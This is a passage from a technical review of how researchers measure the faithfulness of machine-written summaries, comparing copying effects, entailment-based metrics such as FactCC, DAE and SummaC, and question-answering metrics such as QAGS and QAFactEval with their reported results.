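Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found a similar effect with longer false passages about news events. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told to settle conflicts with the answer it judged correct, it adopted the passage's false answer in 42.7% of cases for events before its training data ended and 92.0% for later events. When it was told to check the passage's reliability and then answer from it, the rate for the earlier events rose to 74.8%. Lai and Huang count these answers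 as errors, but a faithful summary of the passage would have to report the same claims.

A request to summarize a document resembles the prompts that put the passage first, so a current model should usually report a claim that conflicts with its parametric knowledge. This is less certain for more complex tasks. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models often used only their parametric knowledge when they had to combine it with a contrary premise over several steps. Tests that use questions also miss that a summarizer could avoid a conflict by leaving the claim out.

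### Does rewording cause errors?

A summarizer that copies whole sentences can hardly invent anything, although it can still mislead by dropping context. In *FEQA*, which also introduced a QA-based metric, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) collected human judgments on CNN/DailyMail and XSum to see how faithfulness changes as summaries copy less. They set aside sentences copied from the article, either whole or as a single fragment. From the rest, they chose 200 meaningful sentences per system and asked annotators whether each was faithful.

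| System | Sentences copied and set aside | New three-word sequences in the judged sentences | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | |
| Pointer-generator | 69.6% | 13.4% | 70.1% |
| FastRL | 49.0% | 49.7% | 68.3% |
| Bottom-Up | 25.6% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| BertSum | 13.7% | 39.2% | 95.0% |
| **XSum** | | | |
| Pointer-generator | 0% | 97.1% | 40.3% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 98.8% | 39.0% |
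| BertSum | 0% | 97.6% | 60.5% |

FastRL selects sentences from the article and then rewrites them. Durmus and colleagues conclude that more abstractive output is less faithful. The gap in faithfulness between the datasets is large, but XSum's worse references could also explain it.

Within CNN/DailyMail, the amount of rewording in the judged sentences predicts little about their faithfulness. The pointer-generator reworded far less than FastRL but was only two points more faithful. Copying has a clearer effect when the copied sentences, which were not judged, are included. If all of them were faithful, about 91% of the pointer-generator's sentences would be faithful, 84% of FastRL's and 73% of Bottom-Up's, the same order as their rates of copying. BertSum, the only pretrained system, copied least, yet about 96% of its sentences would be faithful.

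A new method can therefore seem to improve faithfulness just by making a model copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a correction. They measured coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the source, for every reference in a dataset. They then divided the training data into four groups by coverage and trained an ordinary BART model on each. On Gigaword headlines, human judges gave these results:

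| Training group | Coverage of the model's headlines | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four points form a curve showing how faithful an ordinary model is at each level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues call a method's distance above or below the curve its effective faithfulness. The table below applies this to BART trained on all the data and to three methods meant to improve it, using straight lines between the four points:

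| Method | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | -3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | -0.6 |
| Skipping unsupported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | -1.2 |
| Selecting among the four models' headlines | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and skipping unsupported words, both designed to limit the harm from bad references, beat standard training but stayed below the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but the Gigaword figures do not fully support this. Loss truncation gained 3.8 points over standard training, and on the curve the extra copying accounts for only 0.6 of them. Still, training ordinary BART on the third quarter of the data worked about as well, with less copying. With 200 articles per system, differences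 of two or three points could be due to chance.

The curve also mixes the effects of rewording and bad references. A reference word that is missing from the source may be a paraphrase or an unsupported detail, so the most abstractive quarter probably contains more of both.

The last method in the table, Ladhak and colleagues' own, uses a detector trained on their human judgments to pick the most abstractive of the four models' headlines that it rates as faithful. When they chose headlines using the human judgments instead of the detector, 98% of the selected headlines were faithful, at a coverage of only 63.6%. So for nearly every article, at least one model had written a faithful headline, often with a good deal of rewording, which means that rewording does not make errors inevitable, although it does raise the risk.

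Faithfulness scores still need to be corrected for copying. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the score of every word that appears in the source. With Llama 3 8B on XSum, one version scored 66.9 on FactKB, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. Because the bonus directly rewards copying, the higher score could come from copied words rather than better paraphrasing.

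The same question arises in comparisons of instruction-tuned models with human writers. In the 2023 news benchmark, Instruct Davinci scored slightly higher for faithfulness on XSum than the freelance writers, but it also copied far more from the articles, so its score does not show that it could reword as heavily as the writers and make fewer errors. To test that, researchers could ask one model for several levels of rewording and plot faithfulness at each level, without training four separate models.

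## How did entailment-based metrics work, and how well?

If a document implies everything in a faithful summary, a model trained to recognize entailment should detect unfaithful ones. Researchers already had such natural language inference (NLI) models and large datasets to train them on, the most widely used being MNLI, with about 393,000 labeled training pairs of short texts. The first attempts to use these models on summaries often did little better than guessing. By late 2021, an entailment-based metric had reached an average balanced accuracy of 74% on six annotated datasets. Its designers credited the improvement to comparing texts of the right length, but later tests showed that better training data also mattered.

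### Re-ranking summaries

A summarizer usually considers many candidate summaries and outputs the one it ranks highest. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether an NLI model could choose a more faithful candidate. They scored each candidate $S$, with sentences $s_1,\dots,s_n$, as follows:

$$\sigma(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d\in D}N(d,s_j)$$

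$N(d,s_j)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the document sentence $d$ implies the summary sentence $s_j$. The formula takes the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages these values.

Crowd workers judged five candidates for each of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. For 107 of the articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a better ranking could help. The table shows how often an incorrect summary came first, and how many articles gained or lost a correct one compared with the summarizer's own ranking:

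| Ranking method | Incorrect summary ranked first | Articles improved | Articles made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer's own ranking | 42.1% | | |
| Random order | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

All the methods listed below random order are NLI models. The weakest did no better than shuffling the candidates, while BERT removed a third of the errors. Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to re-rank 100 candidates for each of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the result is stronger evidence of no benefit than of harm. BERT, the most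 promising model, was not available for this test.

One article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate summary said "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five NLI models gave this false sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suggest that the models treated shared words as evidence of entailment and were trained on text too different from news.

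They also built a simpler test from 373 article sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. Their best model scored the correct sentence higher 67.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for crowd workers. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes and Herudek, 2020) reported 82.6% on the same test with RoBERTa, a pretrained network similar to BERT. The model was trained on MNLI and Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to make existing models fail. Without the adversarial examples, it scored 78.6%.

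Word overlap still caused errors in the improved model. In one article, a man called Saleh said that a masked militant appeared in several beheading videos. The model gave a much higher score to a summary in which Saleh himself appeared in the videos.

### FactCC

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) that comparing a summary sentence with single article sentences was not enough. A summary sentence may combine several parts of an article, and a pronoun in one article sentence may refer to a person named in another. Their detector, FactCC, therefore compares each summary sentence with the whole article.

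Human labels for training such a detector would have cost too much, so they generated examples automatically:

1. Choose a random sentence from a news article. Because the article contains it, it counts as faithful.
2. Translate the sentence into another language and back. The resulting paraphrase also counts as faithful.
3. Create unfaithful versions of these sentences by swapping a name or number for another one from the article, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing "not".
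4. Randomly repeat or delete some words, so that the detector learns to tolerate clumsy writing.
5. Train BERT to label each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article.

In one example, "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta" became "Snow wasn't predicted". The process produced just over a million examples, about half of them unfaithful.

On 503 real summary sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had labeled, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 51.5% for BERT trained on MNLI. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of FactCC's artificial training data. Before training the MNLI model, they removed every pair labeled neutral, so it had no examples of statements that the premise neither supports nor contradicts, and extrinsic errors are often of this kind. Laban and colleagues later tested a different MNLI model on the same sentences with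 whole articles as input, and it scored 61.3%.

A version of FactCC that also highlights the relevant article passage and the suspected error helped human annotators. With the highlights, crowd workers took 178 seconds per item instead of 225, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25. Some of the increase in agreement may have come from workers following the same highlights.

FactCC did not transfer well to XSum summaries, whose errors differ from the artificial ones it was trained on. Laban and colleagues found that its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on its own test set but 57.6% on XSum. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognize FactCC's corrupted sentences without seeing the articles. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common label. A detector trained on this data can therefore do well by noticing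 odd sentences instead of checking them against the article.

Utama and colleagues designed Falsesum to produce more natural errors. It blanks out parts of a human-written summary and has a language model fill the gaps, either with material from elsewhere in the article (an intrinsic error) or with something invented (an extrinsic error). A classifier that could not see the articles recognized these errors less easily, with 69% accuracy. But Falsesum sometimes failed to introduce an error. In a manual check of 200 summaries meant to be false, 14% of those with planned intrinsic errors and 19% of those with planned extrinsic errors were faithful.

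### Checking one grammatical link at a time

A single score for a sentence does not show where the error is. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, introduced dependency arc entailment (DAE), which checks whether the article supports the grammatical links between words in a sentence. For the false sentence about Malcolm Fraser's house, the article supports the link between "home" and "built" but not the one between "built" and "inspection". Goyal and Durrett later applied DAE to XSum's reference summaries.

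The model reads the source and the summary together. For each link in the summary, it combines its numerical representations of the two words with one for the type of link, then estimates the probability that the source supports the relationship. The sentence's score is the average over all its links:

$$F(h,x)=\frac{1}{|d(h)|}\sum_{a\in d(h)}F_a(a,x)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $h$ is the summary sentence, $d(h)$ is its set of links, and $F_a(a,x)$ is the probability for link $a$. Strictly, one unsupported link makes the whole sentence unfaithful, but Goyal and Durrett found that using the lowest probability gave unstable results. The average can hide an error, since a sentence with nine links scored 1 and one scored 0 still gets 0.9. In 2021, they applied the method to whole articles and instead labeled a summary unfaithful if any link lacked support.

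To avoid labeling links by hand, Goyal and Durrett had a paraphrasing model write ten versions of each sentence, ranked from most to least probable. They assumed that the lowest-ranked versions would contain errors. A link in one of the bottom three counted as supported if it also occurred in the original sentence or in a known good paraphrase. Other links received no label if they also appeared in the top-ranked version, and counted as unsupported if they did not. These labels agreed with Goyal and Durrett's own judgments 82% of the time.

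On Falke and colleagues' test with 373 pairs of summary sentences, DAE ranked the correct sentence higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for crowd workers and 70.0% for FactCC. Much of DAE's success came from the underlying network, because the same network trained on ordinary MNLI sentences reached 82.0%, about six pairs fewer. Counting how many of a summary's links also appeared in the source gave 74.8%, better than FactCC.

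Links had a clearer advantage when the models were trained on the same amount of data. With 42,000 examples derived from MNLI, the link-level model scored 78.5% and the sentence-level model 68.8%. Goyal and Durrett's 2021 XSum detector reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 65.6% for a model trained on the same summaries with only one label each. The more detailed link-level labels may explain part of the difference.

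DAE has no separate way to represent negation or words such as "all" and "some", so it relies on the network to capture them from context. It was also less accurate on synonyms than on invented content or swapped subjects and objects.

### SummaC

Laban and colleagues returned to ordinary NLI models. Their method, SummaC, splits both the article and the summary into sentences and calculates an entailment probability for every pair. In their example, the article has four sentences and the summary has three:

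| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The highest values for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the third has almost no support. The simpler version of SummaC averages these values to give a score of 0.67. An NLI model that compared the whole article with the whole summary gave an entailment probability of 0.91, so it did not detect the problem.

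Because the score is an average, it can rise without any error being corrected. Adding a fourth sentence with support of 0.99 raises the score to 0.75, although the unsupported sentence is still there. In a longer summary, the average can hide an isolated error. Nine sentences at 0.99 and one at 0.04 give a score of 0.90.

Using the lowest value instead of the average would prevent this, but then one mistake by the NLI model could give a faithful summary a low score. In Laban and colleagues' tests, using the lowest value reduced balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%.

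The simpler version, which needs no training of its own, is also vulnerable to mistakes in the other direction. Articles in the FactCC test set average 33 sentences, so each summary sentence has 33 chances to receive a mistakenly high score. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses all the scores for each summary sentence. It sorts them into 50 equal ranges, such as 0 to 0.02, and counts the scores in each. A convolutional layer, which here amounts to a weighted sum, turns the counts into one score for the summary sentence:

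$$s_j=\sum_{h=1}^{50}w_h n_{hj}$$

Here $n_{hj}$ is the number of article sentences whose score for summary sentence $j$ falls in range $h$, and $w_h$ is a learned weight. With five ranges instead of 50, the first summary sentence in the example would have counts of 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the third would have counts of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Laban and colleagues trained the weights on 10,000 FactCC examples. This version also averages the sentence scores, so the correct sentences in a longer summary can still mask an error.

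The table shows balanced accuracy on the six datasets in their benchmark:

| Method | Falke and colleagues' summaries | XSum | PolyTope | FactCC | SummEval | FRANK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for names missing from the article | 53.0% | 63.3% | 52.0% | 55.0% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| MNLI model on whole texts | 57.6% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 61.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 61.3% |
| FactCC | 63.1% | 57.6% | 61.0% | 75.9% | 60.1% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
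| DAE | 63.4% | 50.8% | 62.8% | 75.9% | 70.3% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| SummaC, simpler version | 70.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 72.1% |
| SummaC, convolutional version | 64.7% | 66.4% | 62.7% | 89.5% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 74.4% |

The best QA-based metric in the comparison averaged 69.4%. On XSum, where models often invent names, checking the summary for names missing from the article worked better than every entailment-based method except the convolutional version. None of these methods did well on PolyTope, probably because its labels count omissions as inconsistencies, and checking whether the article supports a summary cannot reveal what the summary left out.

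In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) identified two problems that make the simpler version's scores hard to interpret. Laban and colleagues confirmed to Glover's team that they had chosen its cut-offs using the test data, which tends to inflate accuracy. Their public code also subtracted the probability of contradiction by default, whereas their paper describes using the probability of entailment alone.

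Glover and colleagues repeated the test with cut-offs chosen on separate data. The simpler version averaged 69.0% with the subtraction and 75.1% without it. The latter is slightly higher than the 74.4% published for the convolutional version, so it is unclear whether the extra layer helps.

### Was text length the problem?

Laban and colleagues argued that earlier attempts had failed because NLI models learn from short texts and cannot judge whole articles. The difference in length is large: Utama and colleagues report an average of 22 words for the source texts in MNLI and 546 for those in the FactCC test set. To test the explanation, Laban and colleagues divided the texts in several ways and measured the simpler version's average balanced accuracy with two NLI models:

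| Article divided into | Summary divided into | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole text | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Whole text | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Comparing sentences instead of whole texts raised the MNLI model's accuracy by 14 points. The true gain may be smaller, because an MNLI model scored higher on whole texts in the main benchmark (61.3%) than in this comparison, and Laban and colleagues do not explain the difference.

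The other model had also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, and scored 72.1% whether it compared sentences or whole texts. Better training data seems to have made splitting largely unnecessary. But the two models also used different network designs, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

Text length also cannot explain Falke and colleagues' failure, because they had already compared individual sentences. SummaC's simpler version, from 2021, uses the same formula with a newer NLI model. When Laban and colleagues used that formula with decomposable attention, the weakest model in Falke and colleagues' re-ranking test, it scored only 56.9%. Replacing the NLI model therefore improved the score about as much as splitting the texts did for the MNLI model. Length better explains the poor result of the MNLI model that Kryściński and colleagues compared with FactCC, because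 that model was given whole articles.

Glover and colleagues tested length again using the model trained on MNLI and VitaminC. They kept at most the first 500 or so words and word pieces of each article:

| Article text compared | Summary text compared | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | Whole summary | 72.3% |
| Single sentences | Single sentences | 75.1% |
| The few most relevant sentences together | Single sentences | 76.1% |
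| Whole article | Single sentences | 76.4% |

Entailment-based metrics worked better when they split the summary, but not when they split the article. Suppose an article says "Okafor opened the shop in 2001. He sold it last year." The summary "Okafor sold the shop he opened in 2001" is faithful, but neither article sentence alone implies it. A method that compares single sentences can miss this support, as Kryściński and colleagues had warned.

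The result does not always hold. Glover and colleagues found that scores based on single article sentences ranked FRANK's summaries better than scores based on whole articles, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.29. Some other NLI models also became much less accurate on longer passages.

Utama and colleagues compared the effects of length and training data more directly. They trained the same network on MNLI, either alone or with 100,000 examples from another dataset, and averaged its scores on four sets of annotated summaries:

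| Training data | Article given to the model as | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whole text | 51.4% |
| MNLI | Separate sentences | 66.6% |
| MNLI and Adversarial NLI | Whole text | 53.2% |
| MNLI and DocNLI | Whole text | 55.4% |
| MNLI and FactCC | Whole text | 69.0% |
| MNLI and Falsesum | Whole text | 74.2% |

Splitting the article helped the MNLI model a great deal, but adding Falsesum to the training data helped more, without any splitting. DocNLI also contains long documents but raised the score by only four points, so training on longer texts was not enough. The training examples apparently also had to contain errors like those that summarizers make. FactCC and Falsesum also benefited from using CNN/DailyMail articles, the source of most of the test summaries.

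An earlier study, *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020), had more success with long training texts. It describes turning reading-comprehension questions into NLI examples with long passages, which significantly improved summary checking, according to Huang and colleagues.

Later methods compare texts of other lengths. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) reports that large sections of a document work better than single sentences and take less time to process. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) proposes first breaking complex summary sentences into simpler statements. When a summary sentence combines several facts, many document sentences support it weakly, which makes the relevant ones hard to find. Glover and colleagues had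 tried dividing summary sentences into smaller units and found no improvement, so the benefit may depend on how well the sentences are divided.

### Choosing among summaries by entailment

Maynez and colleagues had more success than Falke and colleagues in using entailment to choose summaries. They trained a large BERT model on MNLI, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of the faithfulness of XSum summaries, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1.

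The model still overestimated faithfulness. It classified 41.8% of the summaries from the best system, a Transformer initialized from BERT, as implied by their articles. Annotators judged only 26.9% of that system's summaries faithful, even though a summary counted as unfaithful only when all three annotators agreed that it was.

For each of 500 articles, Maynez and colleagues then took one summary from each of the four systems they had studied and selected the one with the highest entailment probability:

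| Method | Faithful | Faithful or true | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the best system | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.4 |
| Select by entailment | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.9 |
| Select after further training on human labels | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.3 |

Selecting summaries by entailment produced 23 more faithful summaries than always using the best system. ROUGE-1 fell by 2.5 points, partly because the method sometimes chose summaries from systems that score lower on ROUGE. Further training on the annotators' labels recovered more than half of that loss and left faithfulness almost unchanged.

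Several differences could explain why selection worked here and not in Falke and colleagues' final test. Maynez and colleagues used a stronger NLI model, and their candidates came from four different systems. XSum summaries also contain more errors, which leaves more room for improvement.

Maynez and colleagues warn that a summarizer could easily get a high entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, since an article always entails its own sentences. They recommend combining the score with a metric that compares the summary to a reference, such as ROUGE. On XSum, however, adding ROUGE could favor summaries that repeat unsupported details from the references.

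## How did question-answering metrics work, and why did studies disagree about them?

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the summary and the document. Several research groups built metrics on this idea while others worked on entailment-based metrics. Some studies ranked the QA-based metrics first, and others found them close to useless. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers compared a carefully built metric from one family with a weak one from the other, and each study used different summaries.

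### QAGS

The metric by Wang and colleagues, called QAGS, works in five steps:

1. Pick ten names and noun phrases from the summary.
2. For each phrase, have a BART model write ten questions that the phrase should answer. The model learned to do this from NewsQA, a set of questions that people wrote about CNN articles.
3. Drop duplicates, very short questions and questions that the answering model finds unanswerable, then keep the 20 most probable.
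4. Have a BERT model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article.
5. Measure the word overlap between the two answers and average it over all the questions.

In theory, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim P(q\mid S)}\big[\,\text{sim}\big(P(a\mid q,D),\;P(a\mid q,S)\big)\big]$$

Here $P(q\mid S)$ is the probability of asking question $q$ about the summary $S$. $P(a\mid q,D)$ and $P(a\mid q,S)$ are the probabilities of each answer $a$ given the document $D$ or the summary, and "sim" measures how similar they are. The formula therefore gives the expected similarity of the answers to a question about the summary. Nobody can list every possible question, so QAGS uses its 20 probable ones and compares only the most likely answer from each text:

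$$\text{QAGS}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}F_1\big(a_D(q_k),\,a_S(q_k)\big)$$

$F_1$ combines precision and recall as in ROUGE-1, but over the words of the two answers.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a report on a rugby match in which Leeds beat Castleford. In the article, Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin for the first time in his career, and Leeds extended an unbeaten run to six matches. In the summary, Kevin Sinfield scored the try and Hall "was sent to Leeds Rhino".

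| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Joel Moon | Kevin Sinfield | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | None | Ryan Hall | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

The average over these three questions is 0.33. The third question is slightly wrong, because an unbeaten run can include draws, but the answers match, so it raises the summary's score.

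Word overlap is a crude way to compare answers. In one example, a summary changes an attacker's name from Usman Khan to Faisal Khan, and the false name scores 0.5 because the surname matches. When the question is where archaeologists found some mummified birds, "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" are both correct but score 0 because they share no words.

On 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2 and 0.30 for the best of the other metrics. QAGS accounted for about 30% of the variation in the human scores, roughly ten times as much as ROUGE-2. On 239 XSum summaries, its correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

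Wang and colleagues got even that result only after restoring the BBC's opening sentence, with its first names and other details, to the XSum articles. Without it, both the annotators and QAGS had trouble detecting a summarizer's mistakes. Their XSum labels therefore follow a different rule from those of Maynez and colleagues, whose annotators saw the articles without the opening sentence.

Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the XSum questions by hand and found that fewer than 9% were nonsensical. The answering model was much less reliable, getting 32.5% of the questions wrong when it read the article, compared with 1.75% when it read the summary. For another 8%, both answers were correct but used different words, so the overlap score missed the match. Using answering models that did better on a standard reading test did not bring QAGS closer to human judgments.

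### Questions from the summary, the document or both

FEQA, the metric by Durmus and colleagues, also generates its questions from the summary but answers them only from the document. The expected answer is the summary phrase that the question was built around. One summary named Dean Marney and Steven Reid as footballers who could return for a match, while the article named Ross Wallace and Reid. FEQA generated the clumsy question "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" and found "Ross Wallace" in the article instead of the expected "Dean Marney", which exposed the error.

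Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, generate questions from both texts. The first half of their score, which they call precision, takes questions from the summary and checks the answers against the document, much as FEQA does. The second half, recall, takes questions from the document and checks whether the summary answers them:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\sum_q w(q)\,\big(1-u(q)\big)}{\sum_q w(q)}$$

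Here $u(q)$ is the estimated probability that the summary does not answer question $q$, and $w(q)$ is the question's importance. A separate model learns the importance from the questions about an article that human-written summaries tend to answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Recall measures how much a summary covers, not whether it is faithful. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks where the Changing of the Guard took place, and the article's answer is Buckingham Palace. A summary that wrongly names St James's Palace still gets credit for recall because it answers the question. On SummEval, precision alone had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.31 for recall alone and 0.42 for the full metric. On the XSum summaries from the QAGS study, the figures were 0.33, 0.14 and 0.29. Precision alone is therefore better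 for measuring only faithfulness.

This probably also explains an odd result in SummaC, where QuestEval had the highest balanced accuracy on PolyTope, at 70.3%. PolyTope's labels count omissions as errors, and recall detects omissions. When another group relabeled PolyTope so that omissions and additions no longer counted, QuestEval fell behind six of the seven entailment-based metrics tested.

### Testing the parts separately

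That group was Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*. They wanted to know which parts of a QA-based metric mattered, so they changed one part at a time and kept the rest at their best settings. With the best choice for every part, the average balanced accuracy on validation data was 77.5%. The last column shows how far it fell with each alternative:

| Part of the metric | Best choice | Alternative | Accuracy with the alternative |
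|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | Short noun phrases | Names only | 66.4% |
| Question generator | BART trained on QA2D | QuestEval's generator | 67.0% |
| Answering model | Electra (large) | QuestEval's answering model | 76.1% |
| Comparison of answers | Learned similarity score | Word overlap | 71.7% |
| Unanswerable questions | Filter and penalty | Neither | 67.4% |

The answering model mattered least, as Wang and colleagues had also found, and the question generator mattered far more. The best generator was trained on QA2D, a dataset of statements turned into questions, which FEQA had also used. Its questions mostly repeated the summary's wording and averaged about 17 words and word pieces, compared with about 10 for the other generators.

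Awkwardly worded questions can be easier to answer than fluent ones. One summary said that the former footballer Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The best question generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the answering model found "Townsend's call-up" in the article, a perfect match. A more fluent generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the answering model returned "he shouldn't have been in the squad". That answer scored only 0.30, although the summary was right.

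Fabbri and colleagues handle unanswerable questions in two ways. If the answering model cannot answer a question from the summary used to generate it, the question is probably faulty, and a filter removes it. If the model can answer the question from the summary but not from the document, a penalty sets the score to 0. Without the penalty, the metric would use the model's best guess from the document, which might match the summary's answer by luck. The penalty can also lower the score of a faithful summary. For the summary "The band will perform two shows", the model wrongly classified the question of who would perform as unanswerable from the article. Its best guess, "Twisted Sister", was correct and would have scored 0.80 without the penalty.

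On the test data, QAFactEval averaged 77.8% and QuestEval 68.2%. The paper describes this difference of 9.6 percentage points as a 14% improvement, which is a relative figure. The best entailment-based metric in the comparison reached 75.7%.

### Opposite rankings

The table sets out the conflicting results. The first four rows show correlations with human judgments, and the last two show average balanced accuracy.

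| Study | Summaries | QA-based metric | Entailment-based metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | XSum | Their own: 0.04 | BERT trained on MNLI: 0.43 |
| Durmus and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | FEQA: 0.32 | ESIM: 0.03 |
| Durmus and colleagues | XSum | FEQA: 0.26 | ESIM: -0.06 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | FRANK | QAGS: 0.06; FEQA: 0.00 | FactCC: 0.20; DAE: 0.16 |
| Laban and colleagues | Six datasets | QuestEval: 69.4% | SummaC: 74.4% |
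| Fabbri and colleagues | Six datasets, PolyTope relabeled | QAFactEval: 77.8% | MNLI model on sentences: 75.7% |

Durmus and colleagues compared FEQA with ESIM, an older NLI model that had barely improved on the summarizer's own ranking when Falke and colleagues tested it. The comparison by Maynez and colleagues instead favored entailment, because their entailment model used the large version of BERT, while their QA measure used the smaller one and generated only about 1.5 questions per summary.

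A score based on so few questions is coarse, but this probably wasn't the main problem. When Wang and colleagues cut QAGS from 20 questions to five, its correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.42 on CNN/DailyMail but only from 0.17 to 0.16 on XSum.

Maynez and colleagues suggest three other reasons. Their question generator was trained on text written by people but used on text written by machines. It also put invented content from the summaries into its questions. Finally, a matching answer is weak evidence that a one-sentence summary is faithful. For example, one unfaithful summary said that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the article also gave the answer "coal", which shows only that both texts are about a coal mine.

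Better components overcame some of these problems. When Fabbri and colleagues tested later metrics on the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, QuestEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human labels, and QAFactEval had 0.30. The MNLI model that did best overall among the entailment-based metrics reached only 0.16. The figure of 0.04 therefore reflects one early QA measure more than QA metrics in general.

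But the new result doesn't show that entailment works badly on XSum either, since Maynez and colleagues had obtained 0.43 with it. They gave their model the whole article, whereas the later test compared the summary with one article sentence at a time. That may have put entailment at a disadvantage, because an XSum summary often condenses several sentences. The choice of score matters too. By balanced accuracy on the same summaries, QAFactEval (63.1%), QuestEval (61.9%) and the MNLI model (61.5%) all performed poorly and almost equally.

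A metric's correlation with human scores could also depend on which summaries it was tested on. QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Wang and colleagues collected. Those summaries all came from one system, and about half were faithful. Scialom and colleagues rebuilt QAGS and found a correlation of 0.20 on SummEval, where most summaries are faithful and the human scores vary little.

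Pagnoni and colleagues found that across all of FRANK, summaries with higher FEQA scores tended to be more faithful, but among summaries from any single system, the relationship almost disappeared. FEQA scores mostly reflected differences between systems and datasets, such as the generally low faithfulness of XSum summaries. The correlations in the table control for those differences, which is why FEQA's is zero. The entailment-based metrics also have low correlations, and on XSum alone FactCC reached only 0.07 and DAE 0.04.

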